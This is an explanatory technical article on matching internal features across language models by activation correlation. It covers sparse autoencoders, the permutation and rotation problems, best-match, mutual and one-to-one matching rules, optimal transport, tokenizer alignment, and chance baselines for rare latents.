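# Matching features across language models by activation correlation: methods and pitfalls

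## What is a feature, and why can two models not be compared index by index?

Feature matching is a way to find out whether two language models represent the same thing internally. A researcher runs both models on the same text, records the numbers each computes while processing it, and looks for a part of one model whose activity rises and falls with that of a part of the other. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It is usually applied to transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models.

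### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

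$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

The MLP multiplies the residual vector by a matrix $W_1$ to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$ to return to the original length. Each position in the middle list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation.

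A neuron often does not seem to stand for one recognisable thing. Anthropic gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and it led researchers to look for a unit other than the neuron.

The unit they settled on is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French". The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction $\phi_i$ in the space of activations, so that the vector for a token is roughly a weighted sum:

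$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, and projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ gives an estimate of it. The assumption works well for many features and fails for some. *The world inside neural networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a failure involving a simulated car on a mountain. Moving the model's activations in a straight line from one car position to another produces garbage output along the way, so the model does not represent position along a straight direction.

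Treating features as directions may also explain why individual neurons seem to respond to a mix of features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. For example, suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only the first is present, at strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1. When only the second is present, at the same strength, that projection gives −0.5, and a network that sets negative numbers to zero correctly treats the first feature as absent. Errors arise only when two features occur together, so they are rare if the features seldom do. But a plane has only two axes, so if the axes are neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one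 of the three features.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests the idea on features that a model learned from real text. It trains an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate an MLP layer with 8,192 sparsely active neurons. The small layer reproduces the large one's outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078, so a layer can approximate one eight times as wide. This makes superposition in large language models plausible but does not establish it. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them.

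### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that no neuron marks, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In one common version, the encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$:

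$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the others to zero, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, averaged over a large body of text. Earlier SAEs added a penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, on the total size of the entries instead of setting a hard limit. This penalty also shrinks the activations of features that are plainly present.

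The dictionary is usually several times larger than the space it describes. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an expansion factor of 8 gives 32,768 entries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable units from a one-layer transformer this way (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023), and researchers have since scaled the method to models with billions of parameters.

Each entry of the dictionary is a latent. The encoder gives it an activation on every token, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the model's space. Many papers call latents "features", which causes trouble when comparing two models, because a feature is part of the model while a latent is part of the SAE used to study it. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of latents almost never activate. Several latents may cover the same feature, and a latent for something general may fail to activate on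 exactly those tokens where a more specialised latent activates instead. Whether a given latent tracks a feature therefore needs checking.

### The same information under different numbers

Suppose model A has just two units, one for "French" and one for "computer code". Models B and C carry the same information.

| Token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French noun | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (2.12, 2.12) |
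| Code keyword | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| French word in a code comment | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| English noun | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Model B has the same units in the opposite order. This is the permutation problem, and it affects the neurons of any MLP. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, shuffling the neurons (with a permutation matrix $P$) and shuffling the columns of $W_2$ to match leaves the output untouched:

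$$W_2 P^{\top} \sigma(P W_1 h) = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h)$$

Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and the order a model ends up with depends on its random starting weights. The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary in the same way, so latent 4,071 of one SAE has no particular relation to latent 4,071 of another.

Model C is model A rotated by 45 degrees. Its first unit goes up for French and down for code, while its second goes up for both, so neither unit represents a single concept, although no information is lost. A rotation $R$ of the residual stream need not change the model's output, because the next matrix can undo it: $W h = (W R^{\top})(R h)$. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a less tidy case, where three concepts have the coordinates (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) and the system's outward behavior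 is unchanged.

Rotations do not pass through $\sigma$ in this way, because rotating the axes and then applying a function to each one gives a different result from applying the function first. The neurons inside an MLP therefore have a privileged basis, meaning that the individual axes matter to the computation, whereas the residual stream does not. This makes permutation the main obstacle for MLP neurons and rotation the main obstacle for the residual stream. The residual streams of two models also often differ in length. Google's Gemma 2 2B, for instance, has 2,304 numbers per token, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. When the lengths differ, a direction in one stream cannot be compared directly with a direction in the other.

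Units in different models can be compared by their activations on the same text. On the four tokens above, the French unit of model A produces the series 3, 0, 1, 0, and the second unit of model B produces the same series. This comparison does not use the units' indices, so their order does not matter.

Matching features after a rotation takes one more step, because each raw unit of model C is a mixture. If French and code vary independently and by equal amounts, each unit of C correlates with the French unit of A at only 0.71. If a feature is spread evenly over 100 such units, each correlates with it at 0.1, which is easy to miss. Rotating a direction together with the activations leaves the projection onto that direction unchanged: $(R\phi)\cdot(Rh) = \phi \cdot h$. In model C, projecting onto the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) gives back 3, 0, 1, 0. An SAE fitted to each model is supposed to find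 such directions, and its latents can then be compared by their activations, as neurons can. The alternative is to fit a rotation from one space to the other, which has its own risks. The SAE approach depends on the two SAEs finding corresponding directions, which the loss function does not guarantee.

### Uses of a match

The most practical use of matching is to save labour. Latents start out unlabelled, so an automated pipeline has to collect the passages that activate each one most and infer what they have in common, and a dictionary may hold millions of latents. A reliable match would let a researcher reuse a label from a model that somebody has already studied. Matching also helps in comparing models, for example a model before and after further training, where the latents without a match may be the interesting ones.

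Matching features might also let engineers reuse tools across models. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property from a model's activations, and a steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Both are specific to one model's coordinates, so a vector that steers one model may do nothing useful in another.

Matching features across models is of theoretical interest because it can test universality, the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. Attention patterns and circuits that recur across models support the weak version. The strong version has less evidence, much of it from measures of overall similarity between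 representations that recent studies have found fragile. Matching individual features is a finer test than measuring overall similarity. The answer matters because, if only weak universality holds, researchers might learn little about one model from even a complete account of another.

### Are neurons good enough after all?

The case for SAEs starts from the premise that neurons are poor units of analysis. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped to establish that premise, now argues against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz excerpts at length in the newsletter thezvi. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, counted separately) have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About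 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

On this account, most apparent jumbles come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that responds to one pattern also comes to respond to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, and Cammarata found "pr" words in the addresses when he decoded them.

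Cammarata's best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was a textbook example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of V shapes. It also fires for the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

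Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata accepts descriptions that are too broad to count as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that neurons that make sense individually may do something unforeseen in combination.

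In 2023 Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The 90% for Qwen3-32B comes from a different model and a different method. It is fairer to compare results on GPT-2 XL alone, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large change, but it reflects better tools and a more generous criterion as much as it reflects the network. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper.

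*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that neurons are usable. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, which is on a par with SAE latents. Circuits built from the MLP's output, after $W_2$ has mixed the neurons together, had to be about 100 times larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues suspect that the loss of the privileged basis is the reason.

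If Cammarata is even mostly right, matching neurons directly becomes more attractive. Permutation would be the main remaining obstacle, and researchers would not need an SAE, which can introduce dead or duplicate latents. This would not help with the residual stream, whose axes would still be arbitrary. Even if each neuron has one clear function, those functions may differ between models. Cammarata reports that bigger models learn narrower neurons, so a small model's neuron for legal language could correspond to half a dozen neurons in a large one, each matching only part of its activity.

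## How are features paired by the correlation of their activations?

Researchers matched units between neural networks before large language models existed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design and training images but different random starting weights. All four were about equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). To find out whether the networks had also learned the same things, Li and colleagues showed them the same images, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and correlated every unit of one network with every unit of another. They treated highly correlated units as counterparts.

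Others later applied the method to the neurons of transformers, using up to 100 million tokens of text instead of images. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues extended it to SAE latents. They trained two one-layer transformers from different random seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and recorded each latent's activations on about 41 million tokens as a vector. They then compared latents by the correlation between their vectors, which they call activation similarity. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, the most correlated latent in the other model's SAE was another Arabic latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

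Later studies mostly follow the same method. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied it to the transformer Pythia-160M and to Mamba-130M, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) and *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pair features this way, then compare the geometry of the two models' latents.

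Researchers don't have to search for matching features when they apply the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) to both models, because each latent's counterpart is the latent with the same number. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applies SAEs trained on Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B to versions of those models with further training on code or mathematics. With two separate SAEs, or with neurons, researchers have to build a table of correlations and decide how to choose pairs from it.

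### Choosing text, layers and positions

The choice of text limits which features can be matched. A latent for Korean stays at zero throughout an English corpus, and because its activation never varies, its correlation with any other latent is undefined.

The amount of text also matters, mainly for rare latents. Wang and colleagues used one million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models and compared it with matching, which they ran on 100,000 positions of educational web text. In that much text, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about ten times, the minimum they accept. With fewer firings, one or two coincidences can produce a high correlation.

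Ten thousand tokens from one long document provide less evidence than ten thousand from many documents, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats documents rather than tokens as the unit of sampling when computing confidence intervals.

Because models differ in depth, a study must also choose which layers to compare. Ognev and colleagues took activations from each of their four models at about 85% of its depth. Wang and colleagues used more compute, training an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, and let a latent's partner come from any layer of the other model. Most partners were at a similar relative depth. For example, a latent from layer 4 of Pythia typically had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba. This gives some support for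 comparing only layers at the same relative depth, though a latent with no partner at the chosen layer may still have one a few layers away.

Finally, some positions may be better left out. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found that Qwen3-8B produces some activation vectors up to ten times longer than the median, especially at the first token of a text. When training a joint dictionary, they excluded any vector more than twice the median length. The same precaution makes sense for correlations, which depend on squared deviations and can therefore be strongly affected by a few extreme values.

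### Computing the correlation

Let $x_t$ be the activation of a unit in model X at position $t$, and $y_t$ the activation of a unit in model Y at the same position. Their Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all positions. The numerator is large when both units tend to be above their averages at the same positions. The denominator divides out how much each unit varies, so $r$ always lies between −1 and 1.

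Li and colleagues chose correlation because it ignores the scale of the activations. This is essential for language models, whose activations differ widely in scale. The typical length of a residual vector varies by three orders of magnitude across the four models that Ognev and colleagues study.

Here is a unit A from one model and three candidate partners from another, on a text of six tokens:

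| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |

B is always twice A, and doubling doesn't change the correlation, so A and B have a correlation of 1. C has the same activation as A on the third token, but its weaker activation is on the sixth token instead of the fifth. A and C both have an average of 1, so their deviations are (−1, −1, 3, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 3, −1, −1, 1). The products of these deviations at each position add up to 10. Each unit's squared deviations add up to 14, so the correlation is 10/14, or about 0.71.

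Some researchers don't subtract the averages, which gives the uncentred cosine, $\sum_t x_t y_t$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum_t x_t^2}\sqrt{\sum_t y_t^2}$. For A and C, this is 16/20, or 0.80. Suvorikova and colleagues use this version. The choice makes little difference for SAE latents on a long text, because a latent that is almost always inactive has an average close to zero. If the example had 94 more tokens, with A and C inactive on all of them, their Pearson correlation would also be 0.80.

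For units that are always active, uncentred cosine and Pearson correlation can differ greatly. The series (3, 4, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 4, 4) have a Pearson correlation of 0, but their uncentred cosine is 0.98, only because both stay well above zero. Anyone who compares neurons or raw residual-stream coordinates should subtract each unit's average activation first.

#### Why silent positions count

SAE latents are inactive on most tokens. Ognev and colleagues include those tokens when computing correlations, because latents that track different features can still agree closely on the tokens where both fire. For example, A and D both fire on the third and fifth tokens, where their activations are identical, so their correlation over those two tokens alone would be 1. But D also fires strongly on the first and fourth tokens, where A is inactive. Two points always give a correlation of 1 or −1 (unless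 one series is constant), but the same problem can occur with thousands. A latent for "French" and a latent for "any European language" could agree closely on French text.

The calculation should also include positions where both units are inactive. Excluding them would give each pair its own set of positions, which would make correlations hard to compare across pairs and require much more computation. It would also lower the correlation of A and C from 0.71 to 0.50, though the lower figure is arguably fairer because it doesn't count shared inactivity as agreement.

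Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between two series is to a straight line, so it can understate the agreement between a unit whose activation grows steadily and one that jumps from off to fully on. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whatever the form of the relationship. The results barely changed, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of measure matters little in the early layers of image classifiers, but the finding may not extend to SAE latents, which are a different sort of unit.

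#### A billion pairs

Each latent in one model has to be compared with every latent in the other. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents make about 1.07 billion pairs. Recording all the activations first and correlating them afterwards would be wasteful, since a million tokens take up 131 GB per model if every zero is stored. It is better to rewrite the formula in terms of sums:

$$r = \frac{N S_{xy} - S_x S_y}{\sqrt{N S_{xx} - S_x^2}\,\sqrt{N S_{yy} - S_y^2}}$$

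Here $N$ is the number of positions, $S_x$ is the sum of $x_t$, $S_{xx}$ the sum of $x_t^2$, and $S_{xy}$ the sum of $x_t y_t$. For A and C this gives (96 − 36)/(120 − 36), which is 0.71 again. The program can process the text in batches, add each batch's sums to the running totals, and discard its activations.

Only $S_{xy}$ needs a separate total for each pair. At four bytes each, the 1.07 billion totals occupy 4.3 GB, which fits on a single graphics card and does not grow with the length of the text. Sparsity also reduces the computation. If 128 latents fire per token in each model, each token changes only 16,384 of the totals.

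Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other involves more pairs. The SAEs of Wang and colleagues have 24,576 latents per layer, which makes about 174 billion pairs in total. A program can still handle this by processing one pair of layers at a time and keeping only the highest correlation found so far for each latent.

### From correlations to pairs

The calculation produces a table with a row for each unit of model X and a column for each unit of model Y. There are several reasonable ways to read pairs off such a table, and they can disagree even when it is tiny:

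| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| X2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| X3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The common rules give these results, with best match shown in both directions:

| Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Best match for each unit of X | X1–Y1, X2–Y1, X3–Y2 |
| Best match for each unit of Y | Y1–X1, Y2–X1, Y3–X3 |
| Mutual best match | X1–Y1 |
| One-to-one assignment | X1–Y2, X2–Y1, X3–Y3 |

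#### Best match

The simplest rule takes the highest value in each row. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\rho_i^{X \to Y} = \max_j r_{ij}$$

and call it the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. The rule is cheap and allows several units to share a partner, as X1 and X2 share Y1. It also gives every unit a partner, however poor. The best match of Y3 is X3, at a correlation of only 0.2, so a best match means little until somebody has set a threshold for it.

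The formula has an arrow because the rule is asymmetric. The best match of X3 is Y2, since their correlation of 0.7 is the highest between X3 and any unit of Y. But among the units of X, the best match of Y2 is X1, with a correlation of 0.8.

Dictionaries of unequal size make the asymmetry worse. If one dictionary has 1,000 latents and the other has 10,000, matching each latent in the small dictionary to its best counterpart in the large one selects at most 1,000 of the large dictionary's latents. Matching from large to small gives all 10,000 a best match. A statement such as "most latents have a match" is therefore incomplete without the direction. Wang and colleagues mainly report matches from Pythia to Mamba and give the reverse in an appendix.

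#### Mutual best match

A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. In the example, only X1 and Y1 qualify. The rule removes a weak pair only if at least one of its units has a better match elsewhere. It removes X3–Y3 because X3 correlates more strongly with Y2. It also leaves X2 unmatched, despite its correlation of 0.8 with Y1, because Y1 correlates more strongly with X1.

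The choice of matching rule can considerably change a study's main reported number. Ognev and colleagues matched two SAEs they had trained on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, from different seeds. The median correlation was 0.77 for best matches and 0.87 for mutual best matches. The second median was higher because the mutual rule excluded latents whose best match correlated more strongly with another latent.

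#### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment pairs each unit with exactly one partner, so that no two units share a partner and the total correlation is as high as possible. Three units allow only six arrangements, few enough to check by hand. For larger tables, the standard method is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best arrangement without trying them all.

The assignment can separate even the strongest pair in the table, as it does with X1 and Y1 in the example. Keeping them together would give a total of at most 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.7, while pairing X1 with Y2 and X2 with Y1 gives 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8. X3 is then matched with Y3, at a correlation of only 0.2, because Y2 is already taken.

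One-to-one assignment also produced some poor matches in Li and colleagues' image classifiers. For most units, especially those with high correlations, it chose the same partner as best match. Where the two methods differed, the assigned partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces where another uses five, so the sixth unit is paired with one that is almost unrelated.

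One-to-one assignment is also slow. According to the research group EleutherAI, its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, so doubling the size of the dictionaries multiplies the time by eight. Assignment is the right rule when double counting would be a problem, for instance when reordering one network's units to line up with another's. Otherwise best match is often good enough. Its total can never be lower than an assignment's, because each unit gets the highest value in its row. In the example, the total is 2.4 for best match and 1.8 for assignment. Ognev and colleagues use best match for this reason, as a generous estimate of what any one-to-one matching of separately trained SAEs could achieve.

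#### Dividing a latent among several partners

All these rules are meant to find a single counterpart for each feature, but one may not exist. In the networks of Li and colleagues, 17% of the units in the first layer had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Some of the unmatched units corresponded to small groups of units in the other network. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each unit of one network from the units of the other, with a penalty that favours using few of them. An average of 4.7 units predicted each unit fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. Units in the deeper layers were hard to predict even without the penalty, so it is unclear whether they had no counterparts or the fitting failed to find them.

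Suvorikova and colleagues handle groups of latents with optimal transport, the mathematical theory of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. They assign each latent a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. A transport plan $P$ moves all the mass from the latents of one SAE to the latents of the other, and the entry $P_{jk}$ is the amount moved from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Row $j$ of $P$ must sum to $a_j$, the mass of latent $j$, and column $k$ must sum to $b_k$, the mass of latent $k$.

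Moving mass between similar latents is cheap. The cost per unit of mass is $c_{jk} = 2(1 - s_{jk})$, where $s_{jk}$ is the uncentred cosine of the two latents' activations. The plan is the solution of

$$P_\varepsilon = \arg\min_{P} \; \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\, c_{jk} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The last term measures how far $P$ is from a plan in which every latent spreads its mass over all possible partners in proportion to their capacity. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore gives a more diffuse plan. The term also guarantees a unique solution, which Sinkhorn's method finds by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until both have the right totals.

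To apply this to the small table, treat its entries as cosines and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 have masses of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Y1, Y2 and Y3 have masses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The best plan is then:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| X2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The plan splits X1's mass equally between Y1 and Y2, which is reasonable because X1 correlates with them at 0.9 and 0.8. When one latent corresponds to several in the other dictionary, the plan gives the share of each, whereas the other rules would give one mediocre match or none. With equal masses and no penalty, the best plan for this table would be the one-to-one assignment.

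A latent can send a large share of its mass to a poor match. Half the mass of X3 goes to Y3, with which it has almost nothing in common, because all the mass must be assigned and Y2 can take no more. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of each latent's mass goes to partners above a chosen similarity. With a threshold of 0.5, this is all the mass of X1 and X2, and half the mass of X3. A latent's shares also depend on every other latent in both dictionaries, while its best match depends only on its own row.

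Suvorikova and colleagues have so far used the method on SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. One version compares latents' directions, which requires the SAEs to share a space. Another compares the latents' activations, which requires only a common set of positions, so it should also work across models.

### When models divide the text differently

Comparing activations by position assumes that position 500 in one model is the same piece of text as position 500 in the other. This is true only if both models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9", which leaves the two series misaligned from that point on. Most models from different companies use different tokenizers. Early studies avoided the problem by comparing models with the same tokenizer. Bricken and colleagues used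 two copies of one design, and Wang and colleagues used Pythia and Mamba models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by matching the text itself. Their algorithm goes through both lists of tokens in parallel:

1. Skip any tokens that contain only white space or special markers.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the two strings are the same, record both activations and move on by one token in each model.
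3. If the strings differ, add the next token to whichever string is shorter, and compare again. Repeat until the strings agree.
4. Record the activation at the last token of each window, and continue after it.

In the example, "1989" and "198" differ. The second string is shorter, so the algorithm adds the next token, "9", to it. Both strings are now "1989", so the algorithm closes the windows and pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9".

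Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure from two models to any number. Each step adds a token to the shortest model's string, until all the strings match, ignoring capitalization and spacing. If a window grows beyond 16 tokens in any model, the program skips to the next chunk of text.

Alignment rarely fails. With four tokenizers and mostly English text, 99.92% of chunks aligned all the way through, and 93% of the four million windows contained just one token from each model. Of the nine chunks that failed, seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, and two contained 17-digit strings from the identifiers of scientific articles. Some tokenizers split these strings into single digits, producing 17 tokens, which is over the limit of 16. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who included chat transcripts, found that eight or nine texts in a thousand failed, mostly chats with emoji, curly quotation marks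 or other unusual characters.

A greater concern is that, in the windows that do close, the algorithm discards every activation before the last token. Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that attention has gathered the meaning of the whole window into that token. This seems reasonable for a latent that represents the topic or language of a passage, which would be active on the last token anyway.

Discarding the earlier tokens is less reasonable for latents that respond to how a word begins. Many tokenizers split an Arabic letter into two tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found one latent that fires on the first token and another that fires only on the second. If the other model's tokenizer kept the letter whole, the algorithm would discard the first token every time. The first token's latent would then appear silent on Arabic text and would probably go unmatched. The opposite error is also possible.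 A latent for the token "9" fires at the end of "198" + "9" but would not be expected to fire on the single token "1989".

These losses are small overall. Ognev and colleagues retained between 91% and 93% of each model's tokens, and some of the lost tokens were white space and special markers. But the losses come disproportionately from numbers, rare words and non-Latin scripts, so latents for these have the least reliable correlations. Recording the highest activation in each window, instead of the last, would preserve latents that activate at the beginnings of words, though it would also pair activations from different points in a word, which the windows are supposed to prevent.

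## How high a correlation can arise by chance?

Even a unit with no counterpart in the other model has a best match, and with tens of thousands of candidates, that match will always have a correlation above zero. To judge a best match, a researcher needs to know how high the best correlation would be among that many unrelated candidates. That depends heavily on how often the units fire.

### The best of many unrelated candidates

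The simplest case is a unit that is active on every token, with activations that roughly follow a bell curve. If two such units are unrelated and the tokens are independent, their correlation over $N$ positions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 30,000 positions, that is 0.006. The highest of $F$ such correlations lies several standard deviations up, at about

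$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{N}}$$

With 32,768 candidates, $\ln F$ is 10.4, so the best match reaches about 0.03 by chance.

The chance level depends much more on the length of the text than on the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues let a latent's partner come from any of 24 layers, which multiplies the number of candidates by 24 but raises the chance level by only 15%. Halving the length of the text raises it by 41%.

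*Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives a more exact limit, $\sqrt{1 - F^{-2/(N-2)}}$, which also works for short texts. The candidates can have any distribution, as long as the unit being matched is Gaussian and the positions are independent. The two formulas agree at 30,000 positions. At 100 positions, Zhang's limit is 0.44, so a best match of 0.4 would be unremarkable.

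A correction for chance must account for the number of candidates, because the best-match rule picks the highest correlation among them. If the threshold is the correlation that a single unrelated pair would exceed only 5% of the time, then on average about 1,638 of 32,768 unrelated candidates will exceed it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrated the same problem with similarity scores for whole layers. They built pairs of artificial models out of random numbers, compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. That score rose with the number of layers although the models had nothing in common, and it still rose when they corrected each score separately.

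Their solution is to correct the maximum itself. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer line up with the other's, repeat the entire search, and record the new maximum. After $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled maxima at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1}$$

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, linear CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. The correlation fell to 0.45 after Gröger and colleagues corrected for the search and for a related bias that affects wide models.

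### Latents that rarely fire

SAE latents are silent on most tokens, so the bell-curve calculation can be badly wrong for them. Suppose that a latent is either off (0) or on (1). One latent fires at $n$ of the $N$ positions, another fires at $m$, and they fire together at $c$. Every sum in the formula for the correlation is then a simple count: $S_x = S_{xx} = n$, $S_y = S_{yy} = m$ and $S_{xy} = c$. This gives

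$$r = \frac{Nc - nm}{\sqrt{n(N-n)}\,\sqrt{m(N-m)}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

The approximation works when both latents are rare and $c$ is well above $nm/N$, the number of shared firings to expect by chance.

If two latents each fire once, on the same token, then $n = m = c = 1$ and the exact formula gives $(N-1)/(N-1) = 1$, so a single coincidence can produce a perfect correlation. More text helps only if at least one of the latents fires again.

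The next table shows how high a correlation chance alone would produce on 100,000 positions, assuming 32,768 unrelated candidates that each fire as often as the latent, at random positions.

| Firings of each latent | Shared firings with the best candidate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, for 28% of latents | 1 |
| 2 | 1, for 73% of latents | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.015 |

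The bell-curve formula gives 0.014 for a text of this length. That is about right for latents that fire 1,000 times, but seven times too low for latents that fire only ten times.

With TopK autoencoders, a rare latent always overlaps with some latents in the other dictionary. If a latent fires only once in the whole text, up to 128 latents of the other SAE are active on the same token, whether or not they are related to it. Its correlation with each of them is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of times the other latent fires in the text. Its best match is therefore the rarest of the 128. If that latent fires four times, the correlation is about 0.5.

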